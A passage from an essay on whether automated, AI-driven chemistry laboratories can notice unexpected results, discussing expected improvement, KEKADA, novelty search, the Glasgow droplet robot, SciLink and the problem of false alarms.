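Chemists get much of their intuition from repeated successes and failures, and there is no obvious reason a machine could not learn from the same ones. At Haverford, a model trained on a laboratory's notebooks chose conditions at least as well as the laboratory's chemists did. A machine also has less need to specialise. A language model can train on papers about both catalysis and superconductivity, whereas few specialists in superconductivity had noticed the French work on copper oxides.

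Instruments can supply some of the information that chemists get by looking. *Data‐Driven Polyoxometalate Chemistry* describes POMFinder, a program trained on simulated data that identifies metal-oxide clusters from X-ray scattering with 94% accuracy. In *AI-driven robotic crystal explorer for rapid polymorph identification*, Lee, Salley and colleagues (2026) built a robot that, under human supervision, uses a camera to distinguish crystal forms of the same compound and identify new ones.

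The argument for learning at the bench is that written records leave out too much. *The Chemical Imitation Game* argues that chemists reason about causes and draw on practical knowledge that training data only partly capture. Its example is a medicinal chemist judging whether a molecule is affordable to make, but Pyun's unrecorded polyacetylene run shows the problem more clearly. No program can recover a concentration from papers if nobody wrote it down, and Shirakawa had to find a suitable one by experiment.

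Even complete records from many laboratories would be hard to combine. *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks* points out that the robot's data on HKUST-1 were ideal for machine learning. If every group that made the compound had published its failures, the data would have been much less uniform because of other differences between the laboratories.

The Haverford results support this argument up to a point. Since the students had almost always worked at pH 8, their notebooks contained little information about acidity, and someone had to run new reactions to get it. A robot could have run those reactions, so the evidence shows that some chemical knowledge has to come from new experiments, not that a person has to run them. At present robots are limited by the operations they can perform and the sensors they carry. The A-Lab, for example, could not regrind a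 sample between heatings or detect its smell.

A better test would give the same language model published text alone, text plus a laboratory's complete logs, or text plus the ability to order new experiments. Chemists with years of practice in the relevant family of compounds and chemists who had only read about it would attempt the same targets. The targets should be unpublished, because the model might otherwise recall a recipe. If the model did as well with text alone as the practised chemists did, bench experience would add little. If it needed the logs to match them, the missing knowledge would be the kind that people can write down. If it matched them only after ordering its own experiments, that would be good evidence that some of the knowledge has to come from bench work.

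Researchers could also spoil some syntheses on purpose, by letting air into the furnace or contaminating a crucible, and ask each contestant to identify the fault from the product's appearance and X-ray pattern. This would test laboratory skill and knowledge of normal results, both of which the Glasgow contest barely tested.

Such a test would need about 175 attempts per contestant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 89% and 78% at the usual 5% significance level. At the A-Lab's rate of about twenty syntheses a day, that would take nine days per contestant.

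## Can an automated laboratory notice what it was not looking for?

Even a program that could recognise an abnormal sample would need an objective that made it stop when it found one. Most autonomous laboratories have no such objective. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists their typical objectives as searching a set of possible experiments efficiently, improving one or more chosen properties, or learning to predict results from conditions. An odd colour or an extra phase affects such a laboratory's next step only if it changes a number the software uses. A few groups have instead built programs that search for unexpected results, and their results so far are instructive but modest.

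### How an autonomous laboratory chooses its next sample

According to Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023), in *What is missing in autonomous discovery*, Bayesian optimisation is the most widely used way of choosing experiments in these laboratories. A statistical model predicts a score for every untested candidate, such as its brightness or conductivity, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A formula called an acquisition function combines the two numbers, and the laboratory tests the candidate with the highest result. One common acquisition function is expected improvement:

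EI = (μ − f)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − f)/σ

Here μ is the candidate's predicted score, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction (its standard deviation), and f is the best score measured so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below z, which here equals the chance that the candidate beats f. φ(z) is the height of the same curve at z. The formula gives the average amount by which the candidate would beat f, counting any shortfall as zero.

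Suppose the best score so far is 1.0 and the laboratory has two candidates, a close variant of the record holder and a strange compound from another family.

| Candidate | μ | σ | Chance of beating 1.0 | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.05 | 0.05 | 84% | 0.054 |
| Strange | 0.50 | 0.30 | 5% | 0.006 |

The laboratory chooses the safe candidate. The strange compound would rarely beat the record, but when it did, the margin would average about 0.12, twice that of the safe one. Its uncertainty would have to rise from 0.30 to about 0.55 for the laboratory to choose it. If the safe candidate then scores 1.05 as predicted, that becomes the new record, and the strange compound's expected improvement falls to 0.004.

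This is reasonable behaviour for a laboratory trying to improve something it already has, but it depends on a believable σ. Canty, Bennett and colleagues point out in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that properties rarely vary smoothly with structure, although many machine-learning models assume that they do. Such a model can predict that a compound is dull because its neighbours are, and give that prediction far too small a σ. This matters for properties such as superconductivity, which can appear with a few per cent more of a dopant.

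Designers can change the formula to favour exploration. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a rule that adds a reward for information to the expected value of the result, then subtracts the experiment's cost and risk. The information term would raise the strange compound's score, but the cost and risk terms might well cancel the gain, since unfamiliar compounds tend to need new ingredients and untested heating schedules.

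No change of this kind helps with a property that nobody measures, because that property cannot enter the score. Suppose the strange compound superconducts at 30 K and the laboratory is looking for a bright phosphor. Even if the robot makes the compound, it will record a brightness of 0.5 and go on to the next candidate. The model's uncertainty is also about brightness, so more exploration would not reveal the superconductivity. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an experiment is a strong check on a claim, but a failure that no instrument in the loop measures goes undetected however autonomous the laboratory is.

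A search guided by a score can still find something new about the property being scored. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a laboratory that first tuned thin films for hole mobility and later mapped the trade-off between conductivity and processing temperature. In the second project, it found previously untested conditions for making films by combustion.

### KEKADA, a program that followed surprises

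Kulkarni and Simon (1990), in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, describe KEKADA, a much older program that treated surprise as the main guide to research. They based it on the records of working scientists, especially the biochemist Hans Krebs. Before each experiment, KEKADA predicted a range for the result, such as a rate of urea production in liver tissue between 2 and 10 units. If the rate was 20, the program dropped its current task to investigate the discrepancy.

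KEKADA then had several strategies. It could change the apparatus to make the effect larger, as the Rice chemists did with the C60 peak. It could test related substances to see how general the effect was, or leave out one ingredient at a time to see which were necessary, much as Akimitsu's group did with titanium. It could also examine each stage of a process separately, or look for a link with another unexplained result.

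Krebs was surprised in the 1930s to find that kidney tissue produced ammonia from the amino acid ornithine, and in one run Kulkarni and Simon gave the program the same result.

1. KEKADA tried to enlarge the effect and failed. It then tested other amino acids, found that they also produced ammonia, and treated the effect as general.
2. It tested alanine, a cheap and reactive amino acid, and confirmed that the reaction used oxygen.
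3. While surveying more amino acids, it found that glutamic acid yielded less of another product, a keto acid, than the predicted range allowed. It abandoned the survey to study this.
4. It added arsenite, which blocks some reactions, and predicted no change in the ammonia. The ammonia increased, so the program changed course again.
5. After some negative results with related acids, it tested whether something was using up the ammonia. Glutamic acid and ammonia combined to form glutamine, which was Krebs's discovery.

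The program detected two of the three surprises itself. It also rediscovered the cycle by which the body makes urea, the structure of common alcohol and how a magnet induces an electric current. Of its 43 rules, 28 were not tied to any one science, which suggests that much of the skill of pursuing an anomaly is fairly general.

But KEKADA proposed experiments and a person typed in the results, so it worked with a clean record of a problem that had already been solved. Its habit of abandoning earlier goals would be much less useful in a real laboratory. If errors alone pushed 1% of results outside the predicted range, the program would get through 100 planned experiments without a false surprise only about 37% of the time. Kulkarni and Simon themselves concluded that it would not make a good experimental scientist in that form, partly because scientists have many more strategies. It also made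 predictions only about quantities its rules mentioned, so the limit on unmeasured properties applied to it too.

### Rewarding results for being different

Unlike KEKADA, novelty search doesn't need a theory good enough to make predictions. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed it for computer simulations of evolution. It rewards results for being different from earlier ones, whether or not they are better.

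Progress towards a distant goal may require steps that look like retreats. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull and loosens when you push your fingers further in. Similarly, a search for superconductors that accepted only improvements on Nb3Ge's Tc would have rejected the oxides that encouraged Bednorz and Müller.

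Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots. In a maze where heading for the exit led into dead ends, novelty search reached the exit in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded getting closer to it. Novelty search also produced two-legged walkers that went further than those selected for distance. Lehman and Stanley warn that novelty search is "not a panacea". Their simulations could also run a very large number of trials with few resources, which a furnace cannot do.

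Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson (2024), in *BEACON*, adapted the method to costly experiments. The usual novelty score is the average distance between a new result and the k most similar results already on record:

ρ = (1/k) Σ dist(y, yᵢ)

where y is the new result and the yᵢ are its k nearest neighbours. Suppose three earlier samples scored 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. With k = 3, a result of 1.05 has a novelty of 0.10 and a result of 0.50 has a novelty of 0.45. Taking the predictions at face value, novelty search would therefore choose the strange compound that expected improvement rejected.

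In practice, y is unknown until the experiment is done, and random error can make an ordinary result look new. BEACON handles both problems with a statistical model of all the measured properties. It replaces past readings with smoothed estimates, draws one plausible set of unknown results from the model, and picks the experiment whose result in that set is most novel. In tests that included metal–organic frameworks and molecules, it found a wider variety of outcomes than several competing methods with the same number of experiments.

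A varied set of samples may contain nothing valuable. A sample can be novel because it is worse than all the earlier ones. Measurement error can also make a sample look novel, and smoothing removes random error but not the shift that a dirty lens adds to every reading. People also have to define which outcomes count and how to measure the distance between them. If a group leaves out magnetism, it will get a varied set of materials whose magnetism is unknown.

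### The droplet robot in Glasgow

The best laboratory example of this approach uses oil droplets rather than solids. *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior* (Grizou, Points and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot, built at the University of Glasgow, that mixed four oils, placed four drops of the mixture on soapy, alkaline water and filmed them for 90 seconds. Such droplets can swim and divide, so chemists study them as crude models of early cells. Software counted the droplets and measured their average speed.

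For each experiment, the robot's program picked a target speed and number of droplets at random, rather than always seeking the fastest droplets. It used all earlier results to estimate which mixture would come closest to that target. The robot then tested the mixture and added the result to the record. Many of the targets were physically impossible, but attempts to reach them still produced unusual droplets. For comparison, the robot also tested mixtures chosen at random. It ran each method three times at each temperature, with 1,000 experiments per run.

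| | Random targets | Random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible behaviours observed at 27 °C | 73.4% | 22.5% |
| Droplets faster than 3 mm/s at 27 °C (experiments per 1,000) | 395 | 29 |
| Droplets faster than 3 mm/s at 22.6 °C (experiments per 1,000) | 93 | 19 |

The comparison between temperatures came about by accident. In an earlier set of three runs with random targets, the third run produced no droplets faster than 5 mm/s, although the other two had. Grizou and colleagues expected roughly the same range each time. They checked the chemicals, the robot and the tracking software, and concluded that the room temperature had probably changed. They could not confirm this because nobody had recorded it.

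They then measured the effect deliberately. The droplets were so sensitive that their behaviour indicated the room's temperature to within about a degree. Longer videos showed six stages of motion with two peaks in speed. Chemical analysis linked the first peak to pentanol, one of the oils, dissolving quickly, and the second to the slower breakdown of another oil, diethyl phthalate.

This is serendipity in the strict sense, since the group found a property of the droplets while comparing two ways of choosing experiments. In terms of the four steps, the robot made and measured the samples, while people noticed and pursued the anomaly. The program could not have identified the cause, because its data did not include temperature. It also had no expected result for a whole run, whereas the chemists were comparing whole runs.

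Grizou and colleagues go further and say that random mixtures could not have revealed the temperature effect with the same number of experiments. This is a little too strong, because the number of fast droplets also fell in the random runs, from 29 to 19, though with only three runs at each temperature the difference was too small to separate from chance. A drop from 395 to 93 is much easier to notice. A search that finds more extreme behaviour gives people more chances to see that something has changed.

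### SciLink and the literature check

SciLink, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, is an attempt to automate the noticing of unexpected results as well. Yao, Samantray and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Operationalizing Serendipity* with a list of famous accidental discoveries, including Teflon and polyacetylene, and argue that laboratories built for efficiency can easily miss such findings.

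SciLink starts from a microscope image or a set of spectra. Specialised programs extract quantities such as the positions of atoms, and a language model turns these into short claims that an experiment could refute. It then rewrites each claim as a question, such as whether anyone has observed a particular defect in a particular material. A second system searches published papers for an answer, and another language model scores the claim from 1 (textbook knowledge) to 5 (a result that challenges established theory). For claims that look promising, SciLink builds a model of the atoms and prepares a DFT calculation. It can also recommend the next measurement.

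| Sample | What SciLink reported | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| A single layer of molybdenum disulphide | Missing sulphur atoms arranged in lines | 2 |
| Disordered graphene oxide | Highly conducting patches linked to leftover oxygen or defects; wrinkles, after an expert's hint | 3 |
| A film of an organic semiconductor | Separate regions that emit light differently | 2 |

Yao and colleagues present these as demonstrations, not discoveries. The low scores are useful because they could keep a group from spending months on something already published. For the semiconductor film, SciLink sensibly proposed scanning the brightest spots more closely, in steps of 5 nanometres.

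SciLink sometimes reads too much into its data. Its DFT calculations take hours or days, while many microscopes deliver an image in seconds or minutes. Its literature search did not read figures, so it could call a result new when a published graph already showed it. The Exxon chemists, for example, published a spectrum with a peak for a sixty-atom molecule but did not write that the molecule was special. Searching for crystals can go wrong in other ways, as it did with MatterGen's tantalum oxide. Yao and colleagues also had no large set of unpublished data for testing whether SciLink's finds are really new.

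Some of the same researchers have also let a laboratory choose between explanations while it measures. In *Hypothesis learning in automated experiment*, Ziatdinov, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave a program several possible formulas for how a property changes across a phase transition. The program favoured formulas that reduced its overall uncertainty and used them to pick the next measurement. On artificial data it identified the right formula within 15 steps, but the basic version failed if the right formula was not on the list, which is a serious limitation when looking for the unexpected. *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments* (2026) adds a language model so that hypotheses no longer have to come from a fixed list.

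There still seems to be no well-documented case in which a machine was the first to flag an unplanned and important finding about a solid. The closest case is the droplet robot, where people flagged the finding.

### A hundred false alarms for one discovery

Writing a program that flags odd results is easy. The difficulty is that nearly all odd results come from dirt, faults and chance. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 samples, one of which is a true novelty. Its detector catches 95% of true novelties and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary samples. It will then raise about 100 false alarms for that one discovery. The probability that any given alarm is real is

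P = sp / [sp + r(1 − p)]

where s is the detector's sensitivity (0.95), r is its false-positive rate (0.01) and p is the share of samples that are truly novel (0.0001). The answer is 0.0094, or slightly less than 1%. A detector that sounds excellent is wrong more than 99 times out of 100, because novelties are so rare.

The time needed to check flagged samples depends on who checks them. A robot that makes twenty samples a day, as the A-Lab does, needs 500 days to make the original 10,000 and only five more to remake the hundred or so that it flagged. A chemist who spends two days on each flagged sample needs 200 working days, and would probably stop paying attention long before the end.

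Background knowledge can rule out many alarms before anyone repeats an experiment. The software could compare an odd X-ray pattern with those of likely impurities, or check whether the same furnace gave strange results all week. Suppose such checks dismiss 90% of false alarms but also 10% of true novelties. Suppose also that remaking and retesting a sample is an independent test with the same error rates as the original detector.

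| Follow-up | False alarms left | Chance that the novelty survives | Share of remaining alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95% | 0.9% |
| Check for known causes | 10 | 86% | 8% |
| Remake and retest | 1 | 90% | 47% |
| Both | 0.1 | 81% | 89% |

Remaking the sample helps most, but only if the second test is independent. A robot that uses the same contaminated bottle of boron will get the same false signal twice. The second test needs a fresh batch of ingredients and ideally a different instrument. False signals can have ordinary causes, such as the measurement errors behind some of SPARC's flagged catalyst readings.

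Knowledge can also make a discovery easier to dismiss. A program that had learned about twinned crystals would have had a ready explanation for Shechtman's tenfold pattern. Shechtman had the same knowledge, but he tested for twinning instead of assuming it. A good filter should therefore attach a test to each ordinary explanation and accept the explanation only after the sample has been tested.

Even a confirmed novelty may be useless, as most new phases are. Hysmith, Foadian and colleagues (2024), in *The future of self-driving laboratories*, want people to remain in the loop partly because somebody has to decide which findings deserve attention, and this seems right for now. Canty and colleagues note that some objectives are hard to express mathematically, and recognizing which findings matter must be among the hardest.

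### Leaving room for surprise

A laboratory's designers can make unplanned discoveries more likely without any new artificial intelligence, though every method costs something.

Automated laboratories can reserve some runs for random choices. Ziatdinov and colleagues set their program to pick among explanations at random with a probability of 0.4, because a short experiment gives it few chances to correct an early mistake. In a laboratory that makes twenty samples a day, reserving one a day would give 365 random samples a year. *From Photons to Electrons* (2026) combines random libraries of materials with automated electron microscopy, which allows many more random samples. The droplet results suggest choosing random targets rather than random recipes where possible, because most random mixtures do nothing interesting. Random recipes are still valuable, as they were at Haverford, because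 they provide a record of what normal results look like.

Repeating an experiment can also reveal effects that nobody was looking for. Grizou and colleagues found the temperature effect only because they had run the same search three times. An efficient search avoids such repeats because they are expected to add little information. A laboratory could make the same standard sample every day, and a change in the result would show that something in the room, the ingredients or the robot had changed.

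To find out what caused an unexpected result, an automated laboratory needs a record of the conditions. Maffettone and colleagues observe that a laboratory may not require humidity and batch numbers to be recorded until an attentive researcher realises that they matter. Temperature and humidity sensors are cheap, so there is little reason to wait before recording both.

Measuring more properties of each sample is the most direct solution to the problem of the missing property, and it would have caught several of the compounds whose superconductivity went unnoticed for years. But it also produces more false alarms. If a laboratory runs 20 independent tests on every sample, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, about 18% of ordinary samples, or 1,800 in 10,000, will set off at least one false alarm. Reducing that number to 100 would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per test. If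 the noise is normally distributed, a signal that the original test caught 95% of the time would then be caught only about 75% of the time. Broad measurement is still worthwhile for properties such as superconductivity, where the signal can be enormous, but it is less suited to faint effects such as the bump in magnesium diboride's heat capacity.

Failed samples are worth keeping too. *Physics-Informed and Knowledge-Driven Generative AI for Autonomous Discovery* (2026) recommends preserving negative results as well as positive ones, because failed syntheses, impurities and unexpected phases can reveal unknown phenomena. Stored data cover only the properties that somebody measured, but a later researcher can measure others if the powder was kept. Ten thousand one-gram samples would fit in a few cabinets, although those that react with air would need sealed tubes.

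The treatment of impurities may matter most. Suppose the A-Lab had tried to make the French copper oxide and had produced Bednorz's mixture of three phases. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the software would record a success. If not, it would look for a recipe that produced less of the other phases, one of which was the superconductor. Either way, nobody would cool the sample to test it for superconductivity. This could change if the laboratory followed a simple rule of keeping any sample whose X-ray pattern contains strong peaks that match no known phase and sending it for a wider set of tests.

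### Does automation remove productive mistakes?

Several of the best-known accidental discoveries depended on a fault that a good robot would prevent. Stookey's furnace overheated by 300 °C, and a modern controller would have switched it off. Pyun's stirrer stopped, and an automated system would have detected the stalled motor and discarded the flask. Builders have good reasons for such precautions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a wrong command in a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people.

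A robot makes far more samples than a chemist, so it can have more accidents even with a lower error rate. Suppose a chemist makes 500 samples a year and gets 5% of them wrong, while a robot makes 7,300 and gets 0.5% wrong. The chemist has 25 accidents a year and the robot about 37. Robots also keep better records. Shirakawa and Pyun disagreed for decades about what had happened in one flask, and a log of the catalyst concentration and motor speed would have settled most of the disagreement.

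Robot accidents are less varied than human ones, though. People forget, misread, spill and improvise, whereas a clogged dispenser delivers too little of the same powder again and again. Thirty-seven robot errors could therefore amount to only three or four different experiments.

The main problem is probably a lack of follow-up rather than a shortage of accidents. About 70% of the A-Lab's recipes do not yield the intended product, which at twenty syntheses a day means about 5,000 unintended powders a year. Any of them could contain a phase that nobody has tested, but the laboratory just tries another recipe. The reply is right that higher throughput creates more mistakes, but they are productive only if the laboratory also measures and follows up what went wrong.

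Designers who want more variety can also schedule unusual runs. An accident led Shirakawa to try extreme catalyst concentrations, but a robot could try them routinely. One run in fifty might use ten or a thousand times the normal amount of an ingredient, or set the furnace 300 °C too high. These runs would use cheap crucibles and an expendable furnace. At twenty samples a day, this would give 146 such runs a year, each with a complete record of the conditions.
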